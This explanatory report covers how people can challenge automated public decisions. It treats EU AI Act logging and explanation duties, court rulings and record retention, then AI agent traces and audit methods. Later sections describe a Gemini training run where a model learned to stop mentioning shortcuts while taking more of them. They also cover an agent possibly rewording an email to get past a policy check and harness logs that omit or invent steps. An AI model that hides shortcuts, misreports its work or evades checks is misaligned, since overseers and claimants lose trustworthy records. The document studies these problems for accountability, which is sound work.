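Later events in New York show that meeting all four conditions may not be enough. Lawyers for the detainees reported that between January 2024 and February 2025, the ICE office had released one person and offered bond to nobody. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), they put the detention rate at 99.8%, or about one release among 500 people. The figure comes from one side of the case and does not separate low-risk detainees from others, but it is hard to reconcile with the individual assessments ICE agreed to in 2022.

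The office had gone back to detaining almost everyone, even though the records were structured, the lawyers had the results and a court could enforce the settlement. The difference may be that the IRS commissioner and the Dutch minister could instruct their own staff, while the judge had to rely on an agency that denied having done anything wrong. In March 2025, the lawyers asked the court to enforce the settlement. A judge has since ordered ICE to comply and placed it under continued monitoring until it does, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

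## What the law requires to be logged, kept and disclosed

The New York lawyers had to sue for the detention data, and the studies of American tax audits and Dutch student grants depended on government cooperation. A legal duty to disclose could make such evidence available without a lawsuit or voluntary cooperation, but many duties concerning automated decisions are owed to a regulator rather than to the affected person. An agency may have to keep a log that the person cannot see, or explain a decision after lawfully deleting its log.

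### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, including assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and examining visa and asylum applications. Providers develop a system, or have one developed and put their name on it. Deployers use the system, as a welfare agency does when it buys a risk-scoring model.

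*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. It gives three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and major modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. It does not list helping people challenge decisions as a purpose. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The article doesn't explicitly require a benefits system to log the income figure behind each decision, though a regulator could argue that monitoring risks to fundamental rights requires it.

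| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Who can rely on it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging | Regulators |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Regulators |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Regulators |
| 26(11) | Deployer | Tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them | The affected person |
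| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The affected person |

Providers and deployers have to keep logs only if the logs are "under their control", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. An agency may therefore hold only part of the log if a supplier hosts the software. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities that enforce the Act, but neither article entitles a claimant to a copy of the logs.

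A claimant can instead use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to access their personal data. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that this right covers log entries showing when and why someone consulted a person's data, but not normally the names of the employees who did so. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the authority supervising the AI Act for documents, and that authority can get them from the deployer.

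Many harmful systems may fall outside the Act. Its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule, so a European agency could probably run a similar scheme without these logging duties. The Dutch childcare risk model, which scored people using patterns in data, would be much more likely to count as AI.

### The new timetable and the unfinished standard

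The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that introduces a risk model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the Act requires logs.

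The same regulation also made it easier to check for bias, by letting deployers as well as providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could help agencies that, unlike the Dutch student finance agency, have no statistics office to link their records. For most systems such processing is optional, so an agency that would rather not know whether its system is biased can choose not to do it.

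A finished standard would tell developers which events to log, and developers who followed it would normally be presumed to comply with the Act. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. The European one had only reached the stage at which national standards bodies comment on a draft, in this case CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gave 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the international standard, which would leave developers less than six months before the duties begin.

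The European draft standard covers logging for risk management, monitoring by providers and deployers, and biometric identification, according to *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* by VDE, a German engineering association. VDE lists nothing about what an affected person would need. That is unsurprising because the draft is meant to support Article 12, but a developer could follow the standard and still produce a log of little use in an appeal.

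### Notice that software was involved

The July regulation also postponed Article 26(11), the AI Act's duty to tell people about the system, until December 2027.

From 10 December 2026, Australian federal agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use for decisions that could significantly affect people. They must also state which kinds of these decisions the programs make alone or substantially help to make. The duty applies to the policy on the agency's website, so a person who receives a refusal letter still won't know whether a program handled their case.

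Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to assess the likely impact of a system and publish the assessment before using it to make or support decisions about people. Departments must then give notice that they use the system, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. The requirements increase over four impact levels, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. However, the directive is a government policy, not a statute, so a department that ignores it answers mainly to the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued it.

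There is little evidence on compliance, but what exists is discouraging. In 2024, researchers at Western University in Ontario identified about 300 federal projects that used AI or automation, when departments had published only 18 impact assessments. Many of the projects probably didn't need one, because they were experiments or made no decisions about individuals, so these figures don't give a compliance rate. The directive can also fail to cover tools that influence decisions indirectly. The immigration department says Chinook makes no recommendations, and if that is right, it can argue that the directive does not apply. The directive did not stop the department from deleting officers' working notes every day, the practice at issue in *Mehrara*.

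British departments have also been slow to publish. The government made its register of algorithmic tools mandatory for central departments in 2024, again through policy. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. The OECD counted 125 by April 2026, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many tools departments use.

### The right to an explanation

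The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading ruling on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its reasoning, and a court confirmed in 2019 that the agency had failed to do so. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the court's decision, then decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing more.

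The agency also seemed to have given CK wrong information. According to the Vienna court that heard her next challenge, the score she received suggested that her credit was very good, but the phone company had acted on a profile that showed the opposite. An expert advised that CK needed her own data, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which people got the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule over the surrounding 12 months.

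The Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitled CK to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an explanation might say that someone who had lived at their address for three years instead of one would have passed.

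The homeowners interviewed by Yurrita and colleagues wanted something close to this, a reason they could respond to. The word "actually" also matters, because the agency had to account for the profile that the phone company had used. But a person can't tell from a short explanation alone whether it is true. CK could use her separate right of access to see the profile and correct errors in her data, but testing the formula would still take an expert.

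The ruling applies to public bodies too, and other national courts must follow it, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes. Its main limit is that this part of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court read that condition fairly broadly, holding that a credit score is itself such a decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A benefits office may therefore owe a claimant an explanation if its staff almost always follow a score, but the claimant would first have to show that they do.

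Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this difficulty. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right to an explanation applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects someone, so an official's signature does not remove the right. AlgoSoc argues that the article may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and does not apply where EU law already provides the same right. It should still add some protection where officials make the final decision, but agencies may give empty answers, such as "the system flagged your application and an officer reviewed it".

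It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The July regulation did not postpone it, so the general starting date in *Article 113*, 2 August 2026, appears to apply, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not start until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act, not just its logging duties, so an agency could argue that no existing system triggers the right. A claimant could reply that the article refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have delayed it explicitly. The claimant's reading fits the text of Article 86 better, but the exemption for older systems is a serious obstacle, and a court will probably have to settle the question.

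### Trade secrets and source code

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to tell CK more, saying its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

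This leaves people better off than the Idaho Medicaid recipients, whose state called its formula a trade secret. Someone independent can now compare the explanation with the real calculation, but that person needs the expertise to do it, and the process can take years. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK had won a final decision in Austria, and it sent the case back to Vienna.

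The Spanish Supreme Court went further in September 2025, in a case about software that the state itself owned. Electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check whether customers qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency group, found that the program was rejecting eligible customers, and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts upheld the refusal.

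The Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code. It accepted that intellectual property and security can limit access to public information, but held that they do not automatically outweigh the public's interest in checking a program that decides on social rights. The state was not competing with anyone, so disclosure would harm it less than it would harm a company. The court also doubted that secrecy was the best protection, because outsiders who examine code can find weaknesses the owner missed.

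*BOSCO* and *Dun & Bradstreet* address different problems. As with Universal Credit, the code lets outsiders check the program's rules, but a customer who was refused the discount also needs the household data it used. The code would have been more useful than any individual log for finding a fault like the one in Robodebt, because it would have shown that the system averaged everyone's income. The Spanish ruling is weaker authority for software that an agency licenses from a private supplier, because the supplier's commercial interest would weigh more heavily.

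### Getting someone to review the decision

In Australia, a person may first have to show that there is a decision to review. In 2014, the tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a computer-generated letter stating that he could settle his debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000 by a set date. He borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him he still owed interest and that the letter had been a mistake.

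In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. An official had entered figures into a template for bulk letters but had never decided to cancel the interest, so the resulting letter was not a decision. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, warning that the law has to adapt as agencies hand decisions to machines.

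The majority's test protects the public from being bound by every software error, but it lets an agency disown a letter that someone reasonably relied on. It could also make a harmful automated letter harder to challenge, because courts usually review decisions and the letter may not count as one. A log could have proved that the system produced the letter, but it would not have solved the problem, because the court wanted to know what the official had been thinking. Some Australian laws, including social security law, avoid this question by treating a computer's output as the official's own decision.

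The Robodebt royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department has been consulting on one since late 2024. On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), which would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, let humans override high-risk ones, and give people a quick review.

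Chaney's main example is aged care, where she says an algorithm decided older people's funding for most of a year and no human could override it. After complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and pressure from the Senate, the government allowed staff to change results that were "clearly incorrect". The bill would apply one standard to every federal agency. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* also mentions automated decisions in disability services. But Ky Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill while it works on its own version.

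Britain already has a statutory right to human review of significant decisions made solely by automated means. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed an earlier rule that generally prohibited such decisions, but kept tighter limits on those using sensitive data such as health records. Public bodies and companies that make these decisions must tell people about them, let people respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. These rules took effect in February 2026, so there has been little time to see whether agencies comply.

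The safeguards apply only if a decision had no "meaningful human involvement". HMRC denied making automated decisions in the child benefit case, because staff had acted on the travel matches. If that was right, the affected families would have had none of these safeguards under the new Act. A reviewer testing such a claim would need to know what staff looked at and whether they ever decided against a match. Agencies often don't record this, so people may be unable to show that the safeguards apply to them.

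### Six months compared with the time to redress

Logs kept for six months would have lasted long enough for the child benefit case, where HMRC restored thousands of payments within about three months of the first letters, but not for the two best-known scandals.

If the Australian government had logged a Robodebt debt in September 2016 and kept the log for six months, the log would have expired in March 2017, the month a tribunal first ruled that income averaging was unlawful. The government announced refunds more than three years later, in mid-2020. A Dutch parent who lost childcare benefit in 2009 had to wait about 11 years for the general compensation scheme to begin, which is 22 times the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

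The AI Act requires agencies to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law can change that minimum, so the retention period for a benefits log may differ from one country to the next. Public archive rules often require agencies to keep case files for years, but data protection law requires them to delete personal data they no longer need, except data needed for legal claims.

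Case files can also be enough for governments to pay people back. Australia used its debt records to identify the people to refund, and the Dutch letter register survived for well over a decade. But evidence of how a record came to exist tends to disappear, including the access records that would have shown who could alter the Dutch register.

Six months is usually long enough for someone to start an individual challenge. Dutch law gives people six weeks to object to most government decisions. But six months may not be long enough to finish a challenge. JUSTICE heard of British claimants waiting up to six months for the first internal review alone. An agency that deletes logs on schedule could destroy the evidence while the case is still pending.

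Lawmakers could require agencies to keep the entries behind an adverse decision until any challenge has ended, and to stop deleting logs from the whole system once they have good reason to suspect a shared fault. In Australia, the second rule would have applied from March 2017 at the latest, when the department's lawyers could find no legal error in the ruling against averaging. Keeping every log for 11 years would be a poor alternative, because it would create a large store of sensitive data that staff could misuse or hackers could steal.

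## What AI agent logs record and what they miss

Keeping a log longer only helps if it contains what a reviewer needs. That is harder to ensure with an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as databases, forms and messages. An agent trace is the log of one run, including its instructions, tool calls, results and written reasoning. It can be far more detailed than the records of older benefits software. But the program that runs the agent usually writes the whole trace, and a trace with missing steps can look complete.

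### How an agent run differs from a fixed rule

Robodebt's software applied one formula, so anyone with the formula and a person's income data could reproduce the debt calculation. An AI agent instead receives a goal, such as "update this claimant's June payment", and a language model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. It might search a wage database, ask for a missing payslip, run a calculator and send a letter.

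The more steps an agent takes, the more likely it is to make an error. If each of 20 steps goes right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 18% of runs contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰). Some steps also change data that other programs rely on, such as an address or the status of a payment, so an investigator may have to trace the effects well beyond the agent's own log.

Two runs of the same task can also differ, because language models usually generate text partly at random. An agent may detect a duplicate wage report in one claimant's file and miss it in another's, which makes it harder to correct all the affected cases. Once investigators understood income averaging, they knew which debts to look for. But one bad agent run shows only that the agent can make a certain mistake, so someone has to search the other traces to find out who else it affected.

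### Agents that advise and agents that act

An advising agent gathers information, summarises a file or drafts a decision, and an official decides what to do with the result. An acting agent can change a record, send a letter or stop a payment itself.

Canada's immigration department has used generative AI to advise officers, as in Kémy Adé's case. A tool that only writes summaries may be too simple to count as an agent, but a reviewer still needs to know what the officer saw. Michigan's MiDAS followed fixed rules and was not an agent either, but it did act alone. An agent with the same powers could do as much harm, and its mistakes would be harder to trace because they would be less uniform.

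An agent's permissions determine whether it can act or only advise, whatever the agency calls it. An "assistant" that can submit a form is an acting agent. Advice can also become a decision in practice if officials accept nearly all of it. The British IPIC tool makes acceptance easy by requiring officials to explain only rejections.

### A trace, entry by entry

Suppose an AI agent had handled the case of the woman who earned £1,200 in June and lost £660 because the benefits agency received her employer's report twice.

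| Entry | What the trace contains | What a reviewer might still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Update the June payment for case 4471", plus the agency's standing instructions | Who had the authority to start the run |
| Model version | The model's name and version | Which approval rules applied that day |
| Retrieved data | Two wage reports of £1,200, both dated 28 June | Whether the employer paid her twice |
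| Tool call | A request to the payment calculator with earnings of £2,400 | Why the agent added the reports together |
| Result | A reduction of £660 | Whether the payment system applied it |
| Approval | "Approved by officer 212" | What the officer saw before approving |
| Message sent | The text of the letter | Whether it left the building |

The standing instructions matter because the agency gives them to the agent in every run. If they require the agent to treat each wage report as a separate payment, the error comes from the instructions, and every claimant with a duplicate report is at risk. If they require it to check for duplicates, the agent failed to follow them, and the agency needs to find out how often that happens.

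The log must also keep the data the agent retrieved. An entry such as "wage database searched, 2 results" would not show the mistake, and the duplicate may be gone from the database by the time anyone checks.

International guidance drawn from a May 2026 meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes in Singapore recommends recording most of these things. It defines auditability as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. It recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and the agent's reasoning, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced a decision. The organisation that uses the agent should protect the log from tampering and monitor it for problems. The guidance also recommends that end users be able to inspect what an agent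 did on their behalf. But in a benefits office the end user is often an official, and the claimant may count as neither an end user nor an authorised party.

Common software can fall well short of this. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) examined the code of ZeroClaw, a popular open-source program for building agents, and found no structured trail of the agent's actions. ZeroClaw has a shared component for reporting events, but 68 of its 200 files bypass it and write their own log messages. This is one program, and a government supplier might build something better, but an agency should still ask to see a real trace before it buys.

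### Measuring whether a run can be audited

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that an auditor has to answer five questions to reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action. For each question, they propose two measurements of how good the records are.

| Question | Name in the paper | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the required details kept for each |
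| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases in the record; amount missing |
| Did it follow the policy? | Policy checkability | Share of policies the record can settle; time from a violation to its discovery |
| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered |
| Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Evidence integrity | Level of protection against changes; time needed to verify it |

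Suppose the agent takes ten relevant actions and the log contains nine, so it covers 90% of them. If each of the nine should have six details and the log holds 45 of the 54, it keeps 83% of the details. These are decent scores, but one missing detail can still make an audit impossible. If a policy requires an official to approve a reduction before it takes effect, and the log never stores the time of approval, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed, even if it records thousands of other events. Nian and colleagues call this result "undecidable".

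Phases cover events such as retries, approvals and handovers. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and a person approves a reworded version. If the log contains only the second attempt, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent fixed a problem or found a way around the check. A missing phase is also ambiguous, since it may never have happened or the system may have failed to record it. The "N/A" for risk indicators in *Mehrara* was ambiguous in the same way. The paper suggests that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be needed, and treats this as an open problem.

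The paper counts a run as auditable if seven of the ten measurements meet thresholds suited to the use. Varying the thresholds by use is reasonable, but an agency that chooses its own could set them low enough to pass. The method also works only for policies that a machine can check, such as requiring approval before payment. It cannot establish whether a decision was reasonable.

Keeping better records need not slow the agent down much. Nian and colleagues report on a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Storing and protecting the records would cost extra.

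The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is true under the paper's definition of accountability, which is determining whether the system followed its policy and who was responsible. Redress doesn't always require determining either, as the Dutch compensation scheme showed.

### Work handed to other agents

An agent may pass part of a task to another agent. The benefits agent might have a second agent query the tax office to check the woman's income. If the log records only the query, an auditor can see which agent made it but not who requested it or why.

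Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They trace authority through five layers: a person, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any agents it calls on, and the tools they use. No agent should pass on more authority than it received. If an official asks only for an income check, an agent that the main agent calls on should not be able to stop a payment. They argue that every important action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and remain open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

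This model fits an office worker who asks an agent to book a flight better than it fits a welfare decision, because the office worker both delegates the task and can contest the result. In a benefits agency, an official delegates the task but a claimant bears the result. Tracing an action to the official is therefore not enough for the claimant, who also needs a way to reach the people who can reverse the decision.

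The chain becomes harder to follow when it crosses organisations. The benefits agency and the tax office would each hold part of the trace, and one might delete its part first. A shared reference number would at least let an investigator match the surviving entries. Otherwise, investigators may have to guess which agent did what from the text the agents produced. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's writing so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote it. With all the agents' names removed, the method attributed text to the right agent only 21–24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the other methods tested. It is therefore an improvement, but much less reliable than recording which agent did what.

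### What an auditor can conclude from the records

An agency might state that "an official approves every benefit reduction". Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to check it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A checkable version might cover every reduction the agent made in March under version 3 of a policy that requires an official to approve the person affected and the amount beforehand.

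An auditor can find the claim contradicted, supported or undecidable. One proven violation is enough to contradict it. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every reduction and that each reduction followed the policy. In all other cases, the auditor calls the claim undecidable and names the missing record.

Zhao proves that an auditor cannot reliably judge a claim "supported" unless three conditions hold. The proofs assume that the team running the agent may omit actions from its log but does not invent any, and that an independent system, such as a payment system run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. Each proof compares two possible histories that leave the auditor with the same records. If the claim is true in one history and false in the other, a verdict of "supported" would be wrong in one of them, so a reliable auditor cannot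 give it.

| Condition | The claim is true | The claim is false, but the records look the same |
|---|---|---|
| An independent record covers every action | The agent made 1,000 reductions, all approved | It made another without approval and did not log it |
| The approval covers the details | The officer approved a £660 reduction | The officer approved £66, but the approval record omits the amount |
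| The auditor checks completeness separately from tampering | A signed log contains all 1,000 reductions | A signed log contains 1,000 of 1,001 |

The payment system's list would reveal the extra reduction in the first and third rows. For the second row, the auditor needs an approval record that includes the amount and is not written by the agent. Zhao illustrates the need for a separate record with an invented case in which an agent emails a document to the press. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, that email contradicts the firm's claim that a person approves every external email.

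If the server's log for that hour has been lost, the verdict changes to "undecidable". An approval may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. But this verdict does not settle who should win a dispute. Michigan treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud, while the Dutch compensation scheme treated a missing letter as a reason to believe the parent.

The reasoning is sound, but its assumptions are hard to meet. A payment system run by another team in the same department is technically independent, but both teams may still answer to an official who wants the claim to be true. Zhao has not tested the method on real records. Even complete records would not show whether the officer understood what they were approving.

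### What a hash chain can detect

Suppliers often offer tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any input into a short code, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find two inputs with the same code. Each entry gets a code calculated from the entry itself and the code before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Changing one entry therefore changes its code and every code after it. In a toy version, H multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the entries 12, 30 and 45 produce the codes 12, 14 and 43.

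| What happened | Entries in the log | Codes in the log | Codes the auditor calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | 12, 30, 45 | 12, 14, 43 | 12, 14, 43 | Passes |
| Someone later changed 30 to 31 | 12, 31, 45 | 12, 14, 43 | 12, 15, 50 | Fails |
| The system never logged the second event | 12, 45 | 12, 29 | 12, 29 | Passes |
| The system wrote 31 instead of 30 at the time | 12, 31, 45 | 12, 15, 50 | 12, 15, 50 | Passes |

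The chain reveals later changes to entries, but not events that were never logged or entries that were false from the start. Someone who controls the whole log could also change an entry and recalculate all the codes after it. An outside body can guard against this by regularly saving a copy of the latest code.

Hash chains are still useful. The Dutch auditors could not rule out small changes to the letter register, and a chain with outside copies would have let them check entries made since the last trusted copy. But it would not have shown whether a clerk had failed to register a parent's reply.

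### Comparing the trace with a second record

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested these limits on coding agents. They focused on the harness, the software that calls tools for the agent and writes the trace. They added a hash chain, which is meant to reveal later edits to the trace, to one harness. They then made that harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

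Records can also be incomplete when nobody has altered them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 SWE-agent runs, 19 had gaps for this reason. Across all the harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all came from SWE-agent.

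The researchers altered one detail in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot which records had changed. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10% respectively. A tribunal member who finds nothing suspicious in a trace has therefore learned little about whether it is complete.

The researchers got much better results by keeping a second record, a ledger outside the harness of what passed between the harness, the model and the computer the agent worked on. Software then compared the ledger with the trace, looking for events that appeared in one but not the other. In a test with rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check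 without trusting the framework.

These were coding tasks in a controlled environment, so the error rates may differ in a benefits office. The principle should still apply, since payment and mail systems often keep their own records. But a second record can confirm only what the agent received and did. In the woman's case, both records would show two wage reports of £1,200, and an auditor would still need her payslip or the employer's original message to learn that she had been paid only once.

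### Why written reasoning is not a statement of reasons

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. The model generates this text as it does its other output, and the text is not a direct record of the calculations that led to the action. It can omit a factor that decided the outcome, so a refusal letter that copies it may omit that factor too.

Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to safety for that model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the model's safety card on a training run in which the training process had access to a model's written reasoning and could put pressure on it. Google tracked how often the model took shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) and how often it mentioned them. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while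 signs of them in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

The percentages show that a model can learn to stop mentioning a behaviour without giving it up. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so an agency can't use them to estimate how often its own agent leaves things out. A model can also misreport its work without writing down any plan to mislead, since its reasoning may include only a note that it will now summarise what it did.

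Human officials can also give incomplete reasons, and the Canadian court in *Mehrara* was willing to judge an officer by her final reasons without her working notes. But an officer can be questioned under oath, as this one was. Asking a model for an explanation later only produces more text, which can be incomplete in the same way.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can give investigators leads. If an agent's reasoning mentions a parent's nationality, an investigator has good reason to look further, but nationality may have influenced the result even if the reasoning never mentions it. The reasons in a decision letter should therefore rest on facts and rules that someone can check without relying on the model's explanation, such as the two wage reports and the 55p rule.

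### What repeating a run can show

An investigator could also run the agent again, but it would need copies of its tools, because with the real ones it might send a second letter or cut the payment twice. It would also need the data it saw the first time, since the live database may have changed. The supplier may have withdrawn the original model.

Even then, a correct second run does not show that the first one was correct. If an agent overlooks duplicate wage reports in 5% of runs, an investigator who repeats the task ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing the mistake (0.95¹⁰). The investigator would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

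Repetition is better for testing how an agent behaves in general. An auditor could run the same file 500 times with Dutch nationality and 500 times with another nationality, changing nothing else. If the agent recommended an investigation in 10% of the Dutch runs and 20% of the others, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance and would be strong evidence of bias. It would not prove that nationality decided any one parent's case, because the agent sometimes recommends an investigation for Dutch parents too.

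## Designing agent records that people can contest

An agency could keep a complete trace of every agent run and still leave people with no way to change a wrong decision. Brandes describes a better target, a "sufficient" decision record. Such a record is true, and a person who has only the record and the evidence it refers to can explain the decision, tell how far to rely on it, work it out again and challenge it. Using a set format does not guarantee this. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses, and the format of the EU's public database of platform decisions fully covers only four of them, with no place to record how to challenge the decision.

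*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) made 17 recommendations to American governments after a two-day workshop with officials, technology companies, academics and advocates. It recommends that agencies consider how people will challenge a system when first deciding whether to use one, write a process for challenges into contracts, and test that process before launch. The advice covers automated systems in general. The table adapts it to AI agents and links each record to a failure it might have exposed. The full set of records is a proposal, though agencies have tried several parts of it.

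### What to record

| What is recorded | Who can see it | What challenge it allows | Which known failure it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision, and the legal basis for both the result and the method | Claimant and reviewer; the public sees the rule | "The law doesn't allow this method" | Robodebt |
| Data provenance: each fact, its source and date, and how the agent linked it to the person | Claimant, with other people's details hidden; reviewer sees everything | "That record isn't mine" | HMRC's travel records |
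| Versions of the rules, instructions, model and tools | Claimant sees the rule; reviewers and auditors see the rest | "The agent applied the wrong rule" | Robodebt's untagged debts |
| The agent's authority: who started the run, its limits, and any work passed to other agents | Claimant sees the responsible office; reviewer sees the whole chain | "It had no power to do this" | MiDAS, which found fraud without an official |
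| Human approvals and rejections, and what the official opened | Claimant sees whether someone checked; reviewer sees the details | "Nobody looked at my evidence" | IPIC's unexplained acceptances |
| Effects on other systems | Claimant and the owners of those systems | "You fixed my payment but not my tax bill" | The Helios watch list |
| The notice: full text, date, channel and any sign of non-delivery | Claimant and reviewer | "I never received it", as a ground for a late challenge | MiDAS's unread messages and the Dutch letter register |

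For the first row, the record should link to a signed legal opinion on the method, which a lawyer needs to write only once for each rule. Citing the law is not enough, because Robodebt's software could have cited the Social Security Act in every entry.

The authority row has the least evidence, because none of the benefit scandals involved one AI agent delegating to another. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. An expiry date would be useful in a benefits office, where an agent could otherwise keep cutting payments on the instructions of someone who has left.

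Recording both approvals and rejections is closer to existing practice. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on AI, tells organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, the reason, and what reviewers considered in reaching their final decision. The Home Office told the ICO that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting IPIC's recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Both claims may be true, but only a record of what officials examined before accepting a recommendation could show whether they do reject unsuitable ones.

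The law does not require all of this detail. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log could satisfy part of the EU AI Act's recording duty and still fail to support human oversight. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the Act also treats a model and the tools it uses as one system. An agency that wants to know which component failed will have to ask for separate version records in its contract.

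The agent should not be the only source for any of these entries, even if a hash chain protects them. Zhao recommends naming a second source for every type of consequential action and regularly comparing the two records. A benefits agency could use its payment and mail systems as second sources.

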